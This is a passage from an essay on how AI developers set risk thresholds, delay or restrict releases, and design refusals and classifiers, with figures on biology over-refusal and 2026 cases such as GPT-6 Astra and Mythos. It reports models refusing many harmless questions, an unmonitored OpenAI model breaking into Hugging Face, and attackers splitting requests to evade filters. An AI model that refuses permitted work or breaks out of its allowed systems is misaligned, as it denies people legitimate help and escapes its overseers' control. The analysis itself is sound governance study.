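Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the scores of two models from the same company, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their release dates. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of 16.4, so it did not cross the threshold. However, a developer would learn that progress had sped up only after the fact, and the measure doesn't show whether AI or extra computing power caused it.

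### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, with arrows from each fact to the ones it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, a program updates the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks because most companies treat a threshold as a simple yes or no, although evidence about risk is a matter of degree.

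Their example is phishing. A small network for this could have three nodes: whether an AI-written email is convincing, whether it gets past a company's filter, and whether an employee opens it. The numbers here are invented. A convincing email gets past the filter 40 per cent of the time, and an employee then opens it 30 per cent of the time, so 12 per cent of convincing emails succeed. For clumsy emails the figures are 10 per cent and 5 per cent, so 0.5 per cent succeed. If 30 per cent of the emails are convincing, just under 4 per cent of all emails succeed.

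Suppose the developer has set its threshold at 5 per cent, and a test shows that its new model writes convincing emails 80 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 9.7 per cent. A better filter that let through only 20 per cent of convincing emails would lower it to 4.9 per cent, just under the threshold. The developer can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely cause. With the old model, an email that an employee opened had a 91 per cent chance of being convincing.

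With the old model, 19 per cent of all emails get past the filter, and the average chance of opening a delivered email, weighted by how many of each kind the attacker sends, is 12.5 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 2.4 per cent, but the true rate is nearly 4 per cent, because convincing emails are more likely both to get past the filter and to be opened. The expected-harm formula also gives the wrong answer when its values are correlated. A developer could therefore draw a network for *E*, *A*, *S* and *L*, with an extra node for how good AI is at original research and arrows from it to *A* and *S*.

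Real data can fill some of the tables. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated AI phishing got 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI. Where data is scarce, experts can supply estimates, which later evidence can correct. Engineers already use such networks for rare accidents like ship collisions.

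But Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn the results of AI tests into probabilities, and they warn that a network becomes obsolete unless people keep revising it. Someone also has to think of each node, so a network can include an unlisted scheme only as a single guess about whether one exists, which is *E* again.

### How three developers state their thresholds

None of the three best-known frameworks sets a numerical limit on expected harm. Their main thresholds compare as follows:

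| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, wording of version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
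| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the full work without people | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: builds serious exploits for many hardened systems without people, or devises and executes new strategies against hardened targets | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
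| AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress | Delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates |

Google DeepMind comes closest to the formula by referring to expected harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. Its biological threshold also relies on "reference scenarios", which someone has to write in advance. OpenAI mostly describes abilities, which are easier to test but don't show how much harm would follow. Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", because a company can decide what they mean after seeing the results.

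Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines some of its terms more precisely. For novel weapons, the well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the scarce experts number in the hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These definitions make the threshold less vague, but Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed it.

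A fixed date for comparison matters because small increases in risk compound. If a company checks only that each new model adds no more than 25 per cent to the risk of the last one, ten models in a row could each add 20 per cent and pass, even though the risk would have grown more than sixfold. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can make intolerable risks seem normal in this way.

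Companies also rewrite their thresholds. In version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared the rate of AI progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the rate of progress to be double the fastest the company has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. This makes the threshold harder to cross, as the change to the novel weapons threshold did.

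Companies' thresholds for AI research can differ less than they appear to. Doubling the rate of progress for a year produces one extra year of progress, and so does progressing at five times the usual rate for three months, because (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. Anterola and colleagues use this to argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are roughly equivalent, if "several months" means three.

The gap is wider for cyberattacks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High after it completed the simulated attack twice, and introduced a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had left the policy's cyber threshold unfinished in an earlier version and dropped it in version 3.0.

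Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also made their thresholds less binary. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but has not yet reached a critical level. The new version also requires stronger security against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. OpenAI has treated doubt as a reason for caution. In 2025, it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, as Anterola and colleagues note. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

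### The dispute over false precision

Many people distrust this exercise. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies create deep uncertainty instead of risk, meaning that nobody can calculate how likely the bad outcomes are or how bad they would be. On this view, writing 0.02 for *E* only disguises ignorance. Fry adds that any definition of risk reflects judgements about whose interests count, and that these judgements tend to favour people who already have power.

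Such numbers can vary greatly with the method used, as Anterola and colleagues' figures show. To estimate how often AI-assisted attackers would break into large companies, they used Mythos Preview's 60 per cent success rate in the simulation. When they multiplied the chances of the separate steps instead, they got 8.4 per cent. They report this sevenfold difference openly, but a reader who sees only the $67.9 billion figure would not know about it.

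A different problem is that rare, enormous losses can dominate the estimate. If the original example also included a one in a million chance each year that a scheme kills all 8 billion people, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 8,100 a year. Almost all of that total would depend on the one in a million figure, which is the hardest value to defend. Leaving out the worst case doesn't solve this, because it amounts to setting its probability at zero.

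The usual reply is that releasing a system implies an estimate even if the developer never states one, and that the formula can be used to calculate it. A developer that accepts the other invented values, tolerates no more than 10 expected deaths a year and releases the system is acting as though *E* were 0.002 or less.

This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but doing so doesn't make them more accurate, and it gives a developer that wants to release its system an easy way to justify the release. Halving each of the four values would hardly look dishonest, but it would cut the expected harm from 100 deaths to about 6. The developer should therefore fix its estimates and its limit before it sees the test results, and people who don't profit from the release should supply some of the estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society,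 and that statistics can't settle it.

The developer can also rely less on the average by setting a second limit on the chance of a very large event, such as one in 100,000 a year for anything that kills more than 100,000 people. The original example exceeds that limit tenfold, whatever anyone assumes about human extinction. The developer should also report ranges and check whether its decision changes within them. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for open internet access runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, depending on how much harm cybercrime already does. That whole range is far above $1 billion, so the imprecision doesn't affect the decision. Their estimate for vetted users stays below $1 billion across its range, but only if their guesses about the identity checks are right.

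## Deciding when to delay or restrict a release

A developer that has estimated the harm its system might cause still needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision. Suppose it has finished a model and can release it now, test it for three more months, or never release it. In this invented example, the developer and its users would together lose 120 units of revenue and benefits from the delay, or 2,000 if the model were never released. There is a 2 per cent chance that a cheap destructive scheme exists that users could find with the model's help, in which case the harm would be 10,000 units. Testing would catch such a scheme 70 per cent of the time, and the developer could then block it at almost no cost.

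Four common rules lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Decision in the example | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on proof of danger | Release now | Someone finds a scheme |
| Act unless danger is ruled out | Keep waiting | Strong evidence that users could not find a scheme |
| Compare expected values | Wait three months | A chance below about 1.7 per cent |
| Guard against the worst case | Never release | Certainty that no scheme exists |

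Delaying or restricting a release only on proof of danger can work for a listed danger, because a test may supply the proof. An unlisted scheme can be proved only by finding it, so a developer that waits for proof will release every model until somebody finds one. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored. Constantin quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as concluding that "you should expect the unexpected".

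A rule that delays or restricts a release unless danger is ruled out puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody can prove that no cheap destructive scheme exists, so a developer that required such proof would never release anything. The rule is more practical if the developer only has to show that the system lacks a particular capability, and if failing to show this leads to stronger safeguards rather than a ban.

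A developer that compares expected values will wait, because the expected loss is 200 from releasing now and 180 from waiting. Of the 180, 120 comes from the delay and 60 from schemes that the tests would miss.

If the developer chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss, it will never release the model, even if the chance of a scheme is one in a billion. Releasing now loses 10,000 at worst. Waiting loses 10,120 at worst, because the tests might miss the scheme and the delay adds its own loss. Never releasing loses at most 2,000. Limiting the chance of a very large loss is a more sensible way to take the worst case seriously, because the decision still depends on how likely that case is.

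### What a delay is worth

If the chance that a findable scheme exists is 2 per cent, waiting avoids 0.02 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 140 units of expected harm and loses 120, a net gain of 20. Waiting remains the better choice as long as that chance is above 120 ÷ (0.7 × 10,000), or about 1.7 per cent, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. Two advisers who put the chance at 5 and 30 per cent should both favour the delay and can settle their disagreement later, but if one of them put it at 1 per cent, they would have to settle it before deciding.

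Waiting has a value of its own when a decision can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. The owner can develop the land later but can't make it wild again. Leaving it alone is therefore worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because the owner can still use whatever they learn. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) similarly shows that planners who treat average benefits as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

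A developer can likewise release a delayed model later, but it can't make users forget what they have learned from a released one. This matters less for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, which the developer can switch off, than for an open-weight model, which it can't recall. If switching the model off at the first sign of trouble would prevent 40 per cent of the harm, the delay in the example avoids only 84 units and is no longer worthwhile. The delay is worthwhile only if at least 86 per cent of the harm would happen even with the switch-off.

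A delay helps only if the developer or others use the time well. If the developer runs no tests during the three months, or would release the model whatever the tests showed, it loses 120 units and learns nothing useful. Other people can also use the time to build defences, as when software makers fix flaws before a strong hacking model becomes widely available. This helps much less against an unlisted scheme, because nobody knows what to defend.

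The developer should also consider shorter delays. Suppose the tests would catch 50 per cent of findable schemes after one month, 62 per cent after two and 70 per cent after three. Each month of delay has a downside of 40 units, but the first avoids 100 units of harm, the second 24 and the third 16. A one-month delay is best, with a net benefit of 60 units compared with 20 for three months.

If the developer tests for all three months and finds nothing, the chance that a findable scheme exists falls from 2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Another three months of equally good testing would avoid only about 43 units of harm, and probably less, since any scheme the testers missed the first time is likely to be hard for them to find. A developer that compares expected values would now release the model, while one that insists on ruling out the danger might still refuse.

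Testers can also report a scheme that wouldn't work. Suppose this happens in 10 per cent of the cases where no workable scheme exists, and each false alarm costs 100 units while specialists investigate it. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.98 × 0.1 × 100, or about 10 units. The three-month delay still has a net benefit, but only of about 10 units, and the break-even chance rises to about 1.9 per cent. If false alarms happen in 30 per cent of those cases, their expected cost is about 29 units, the delay has a net cost of about 9 units, and the break-even chance is about 2.1 per cent. False alarms also make people careless, since a reviewer who has dismissed three may not read the fourth report properly.

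Acting on a correct alarm can also mean giving up legitimate use. If blocking a scheme sacrifices 1,000 units of that use, each scheme caught saves 9,000 units instead of 10,000. The delay then saves 126 units, for a net gain of 6, and false alarms at the 10 per cent rate are enough to turn that gain into a loss.

When the margin is this small, the developer should look for a way to delay that loses less of the benefit. It could give the model to vetted users during the three months. If this preserved half the benefits and created 5 per cent of the risk of a full release, the delay would lose 60 units of benefit and avoid 133 units of expected harm, a net gain of 73. The break-even chance would fall to about 0.9 per cent. In practice, developers have restricted releases more often than they have cancelled them.

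### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. All its earlier models had used the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but its policy required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. A trial had found substantial uplift without settling the question, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out the danger.

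Under the rule, different models needed different protections. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that its successors might. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it also released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It also checked whether Opus 4 needed protections stronger than ASL-3, and ruled that out.

Preparing protections early made Anthropic's decision about releasing Opus 4 easier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began work on them before any model required them, so they were ready when Opus 4 was. Anthropic still had to pay for extra computing and more than 100 security controls, and its classifiers sometimes blocked harmless questions. It could remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that required them.

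Deciding to restrict a model is easier than applying the restriction everywhere people can use it. Anthropic had made a cautious release decision, but The Next Web reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on about 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

Two months after Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can do research online, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as High for biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that the company has no "definitive evidence" that it met that threshold. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that OpenAI had never given a launch this rating before.

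The test results gave OpenAI reason for concern but proved little. On one set of ten hard biology questions, ChatGPT agent got four right, while an earlier model, o3, got 1.5. If each question counts as a single trial, four out of ten is consistent with a true success rate between about 12 and 74 per cent.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. This makes sense as an expected-value argument, because OpenAI could still launch on schedule and the safeguards were a much smaller burden to it than cancelling the release would have been. The safeguards presumably most affected biologists whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. The following month, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same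 reason.

### GPT-6 Astra

The decision about Astra was more disruptive for OpenAI, because it had to restrict its own work as well as its customers. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests over the previous few days and the judgement of experts that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and expanded its tests of safeguards.

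OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face incident in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slower pace to that incident and to the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Many Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not put a figure on either.

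By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on the second test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

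If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The precautions would have needlessly delayed some of its projects by several weeks if the later tests had cleared Astra. The warning turned out to be right, but one correct warning is weak evidence of how often such warnings are false.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once it had met the new requirements. It judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, but the framework sets no number against which to check that judgement. When OpenAI tested ways to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were meant to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced capabilities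 to a small group of testers. It expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

In all three cases, the developer was worried about a listed danger, but developers could apply the same rule to general abilities. If a new model is much better at original research than its predecessor, the developer could limit it to vetted users until teams have repeated the open-ended search with it. A large jump in research ability would then be enough reason for a short delay, even if no one had described a scheme for causing mass harm.

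### Who makes the decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's policy when it released Opus 4, the chief executive decided together with the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

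Both arrangements give the final decision to a person who also has to raise money and keep customers. The board is supposed to correct for this, but it gets the evidence late and mostly from the same executives. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI writes "we" throughout, without naming the people who decided or mentioning whether any of them disagreed, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group's advice made any difference.

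A developer could improve on this without giving up control of its releases. If the chief executive overrules the safety group, the board should receive both sides' reasons in writing before the release. The developer could also let the head of the safety group alone impose one two-week delay. In the example, that delay would lose about 18 units, which is a small loss if a staff member has just noticed something the tests were not designed to find. An unlisted scheme is likely to be discovered this way.

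### The charge that precaution is self-serving

Critics object that "we can't rule it out" gives a company too much freedom in deciding whether to delay or restrict a release. No test of a strong model is conclusive, so the company can use the phrase only when caution suits it. Announcing that a product is almost too powerful to release is also good advertising, and a company that restricts its model to selected customers may be able to charge them more.

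A company can get credit for caution before outsiders know what precautions it has taken. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for giving ChatGPT agent a High rating without waiting for definitive evidence. A High rating is also supposed to bring stronger security, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by a critic who analyses companies' safety claims, complains that OpenAI did not say whether it had put the required security controls in place. The post adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

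Companies have also loosened their commitments while taking precautions. On the day Anthropic launched Opus 4 with new protections, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of weakening earlier promises. In late 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin wrote, among other complaints, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control.

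In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed precautions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks this probably gave up much of a several-month lead over competitors. He also says that Anthropic's biological classifiers block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and rivals advertise their models as more permissive. As evidence that the danger is real, he says the company has blocked what may have been attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He defends the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

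Thezvi accepts that these precautions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public, left Anthropic little choice. That seems fair. A company probably wouldn't give up months of revenue just to advertise, so the costs are decent evidence against the charge that the precautions were a show. They are weaker evidence that the company chose the right precautions, because Anthropic could be sincere about the Mythos delay and still set a threshold in the wrong place.

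The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because it applies to sincere companies too. A developer can answer it only by writing down in advance which test results count as "not ruled out" and what it will do about them, so that critics can check whether it followed through. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 meets this standard fairly well, since the policy already contained the rule and the company applied it to one of two models released on the same day. OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent meets it less well. OpenAI's definition of High requires that a model *can* help novices, so the company went beyond its own definition to be cautious, and it could as easily have decided not to.

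Some people inside the companies think the precautions fall short. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for Astra, before he resigned in 2026. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson emphasizes changing the culture more than adding rules. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, but it is consistent with their choosing precautions they can afford.

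### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Outsiders can check such decisions only if the company shows them the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. It includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), but Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it. METR, an outside organization, reviewed two sections of the report.

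In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reviewer can reach that view without believing that the risk is high, but a developer deciding whether to delay or restrict a release cannot rule out the risk on the basis of an unsupported conclusion.

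The two reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. To review the section on automated research, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

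METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The dispute seems to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

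Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether a company treats the threshold as crossed depends on its decision rule. A company that acts only on proof would treat it as not crossed, while one that acts unless it can rule out a crossing would have to behave as though it had been crossed. Anthropic followed the second rule for Opus 4 and biology. If it had done the same here, its private statement that a crossing was plausible would have been enough to trigger the warning. An early warning should also go off too soon rather than too late.

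KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much research had sped up. Readers of the public version had no way to discover this, which is a good reason to give outside reviewers the private version, even if they can't publish what they read.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason for secrecy is plausible, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public the same month.

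A developer that had found a cheap destructive scheme would face the same difficulty, but with a much better reason to withhold its evidence, because publishing it would spread the scheme. METR's terms offer a partial solution. They let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, but they know that someone has done it, what the reviewer concluded, and roughly what is missing. Two reviewers working separately would be better still, because the public would not have to rely on one group's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

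An outside review can inform a release decision only if it finishes before the decision is made. METR published its findings on 5 November, 113 days after the last date its report covered, which was too late to delay the models' release. SecureBio's narrower tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks and led OpenAI to replace a version of the model before release. A developer that wants outsiders to inform its decisions therefore needs a quick outside check before each release, and should book it before announcing a release date.

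## Choosing restrictions that also cover unknown schemes

Developers designed most of the available restrictions on AI systems with listed dangers in mind, and how well a restriction covers an unlisted scheme depends on what triggers it. Topic filters tend to miss unlisted schemes, while limits on who may use a system, which tools it has or how long it may work apply whatever the topic.

The usual options, from mildest to strongest, compare roughly as follows:

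| Restriction | How it works | Does it cover unlisted schemes? | Cost to legitimate users | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer forbids certain uses and closes the accounts of people who break the rules | Only on paper, if it bans all serious harm | Very small | A day |
| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Partly, if it judges the likely harm and not just the topic | Moderate, mostly for questions near the line | Weeks, because the developer must retrain and retest the model |
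| Classifiers | A separate model blocks certain requests or answers | Rarely, unless they block whole fields of science | Small for a narrow filter, large for a broad one | Hours or days |
| Limits on tools or length of autonomous work | The system can't use some tools, or stops after a set amount of work | Yes, if finding the scheme takes tools or a long search | Large for people with big projects, small for others | Hours |
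| Trusted access | Only users who pass checks get the capability | Yes if it covers the whole model, no if it covers only listed topics | Large for people who can't pass the checks | Days |
| Staged release | The developer adds users in steps | Yes, but less with each step | A wait | Hours |
| Withholding the model | Nobody outside the developer gets it | Yes, apart from theft and misuse by staff | All the model's benefits | Days, if the model is ready |
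| Pausing training | The developer stops making the model stronger | Only schemes that need a stronger model | None at first, then later models arrive late | Hours, or weeks if security work must come first |

A usage policy can cover a danger that the developer has no threshold for. For example, OpenAI left persuasion out of its safety framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company deals with it partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. A rule against any use intended to cause mass harm would cover every unlisted scheme, but it would stop only people who obey rules. In practice, it would let the developer close an account without first arguing about whether a particular topic was forbidden.

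### What BioTIER measures

Refusals and classifiers do most of the daily work, and they can fail by answering too much or too little. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both failures in biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, which the team sorted into three tiers:

- The most dangerous tier has 249 prompts on narrow topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these for everyone except people who are checking the safeguards.
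- The middle tier has 149 prompts on research that could do good or harm, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Verified researchers should get answers, but the general public should not.
- The harmless tier has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Many of them deliberately come close to the line, for example by asking a general question about a dangerous subject.

Marshall and colleagues put each prompt to 52 models ten times. The share of prompts in the two upper tiers that a model refused ranged from 5.6 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.1, to 96.4 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Every model that refused more than 90 per cent of the hazardous prompts also refused more than 10 per cent of the harmless ones, mostly those near the line between harmless and hazardous.

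The most important finding for unlisted schemes is that one theme in the dangerous tier accounted for over 40 per cent of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on this theme, which the team does not name for safety reasons. The theme was on SecureBio's list but apparently not on the developers' lists, or not in a form that their safeguards detected. A developer that relies on topic filters should therefore compare its list with those of outside specialists, because a topic it has missed may be obvious to them.

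BioTIER is a limited guide to safety. Its questions are all in English, with no tricks or follow-ups, and it records whether a model answered but not whether the answer was correct. Its hazardous prompts all concern dangers that specialists have already described, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how a model would handle a scheme that nobody has described.

### Safeguards change after release

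The same model can also behave differently a few weeks later. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 per cent of hazardous prompts, up from 45.5 per cent in May. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. None of the four models' refusal rates on harmless prompts changed by more than about two percentage points.

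Gemini's improvement shows that a developer can sometimes refuse far more dangerous requests with almost no effect on other users. But Gemini started from a low score, and the last few points seem to be the hardest to gain without affecting those users. At first all the refusals came from the model itself, but by July nearly all came from a filter outside it. That suggests Google had added or tightened a classifier without changing the model, which a developer can do within weeks.

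*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports further changes that autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent a week later, while still refusing about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent over roughly a month, so a release decision that relied on its score in early October would have been out of date by November. The developer should therefore treat each loosening of a filter as a small release and repeat the tests that justified the original setting.

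### Narrow filters and broad ones

A filter broad enough to catch new schemes also blocks a great deal of useful science. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in a million conversations about biology, ten people are pursuing a listed scheme and one is pursuing an unlisted scheme. A narrow filter stops nine of the ten, has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the person with the unlisted scheme, and blocks 1,000 legitimate conversations. A broad filter stops all ten and has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the person with the unlisted scheme, but blocks 200,000 legitimate conversations. On average, the broad filter blocks about 120,000 more legitimate conversations for each extra dangerous one it stops.

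Blocking 200,000 legitimate conversations might be justified if the conversation about the unlisted scheme would probably lead to a million deaths, but not if it would almost certainly come to nothing. The developer can block fewer legitimate conversations by letting verified users past the broad filter. If nine in ten of the legitimate users it blocks can pass the checks, the number falls to 20,000. If one attacker in ten can also pass, the chance of stopping the person with the unlisted scheme falls only from 70 to 63 per cent.

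The remaining 20,000 conversations would come disproportionately from students, amateurs and scientists at little-known institutions, who would find it hardest to prove who they are. Marshall and colleagues recommend verified access for their middle tier but warn that people may share or fake credentials, that institutions supervise their staff unevenly, and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

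The kinds of requests a filter blocks also affect which stage of a scheme it might catch. BioTIER's hazardous prompts range from practical requests to conceptual questions, and Anthropic's models refuse the conceptual ones more often than other developers' models do. Someone looking for an undiscovered scheme has no practical instructions to ask for, so they will probably start with conceptual questions, but everyone learning biology starts with those too.

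Instead of refusing a risky request, a developer can pass it to a weaker model. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one, Claude Fable 5.1 declines some high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences and passes others to Claude Opus models. A biologist whose innocent question is passed on still gets an answer. This makes a broad filter more tolerable, provided the weaker model can't help much with a scheme.

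### The model's own judgement

A topic filter checks the subject of a request. A well-trained model can also consider why someone might be asking and what would happen if they succeeded, so its judgement may cover schemes nobody has listed. At the locksmith school, an instructor might stop a lesson on hotel locks if the student kept asking which hotels had no night staff, even if no rule required it.

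But the model often has less information than the instructor. An attacker can leave out the suspicious question, or split the work into pieces and use a new conversation for each. A curious student who means no harm could also find a scheme while working on something else and publish it. A model that looked only for bad intentions would have no reason to refuse to help the student. The model would have to recognise that the result was dangerous, which is hardest when nobody has seen anything like it before.

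Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing at first, as it did with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had almost stopped refusing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says of models in the research phase that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Because a model may not behave as its developers intend, its judgment of other people's conduct should not be the only safeguard.

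A developer can estimate how far a model's judgement extends beyond its list by leaving one theme out of the refusal training, then testing whether the model still refuses dangerous requests on that theme. If the model refuses 90 per cent of requests on the themes it was trained on and 60 per cent on the missing one, its judgement generalises fairly well. If it refuses only 10 per cent on the missing one, it has mostly learned a list. The test would probably overstate how well the model generalises to unknown schemes, because its other training data is likely to include warnings about any danger that people already know about.

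### Limits on tools and long projects

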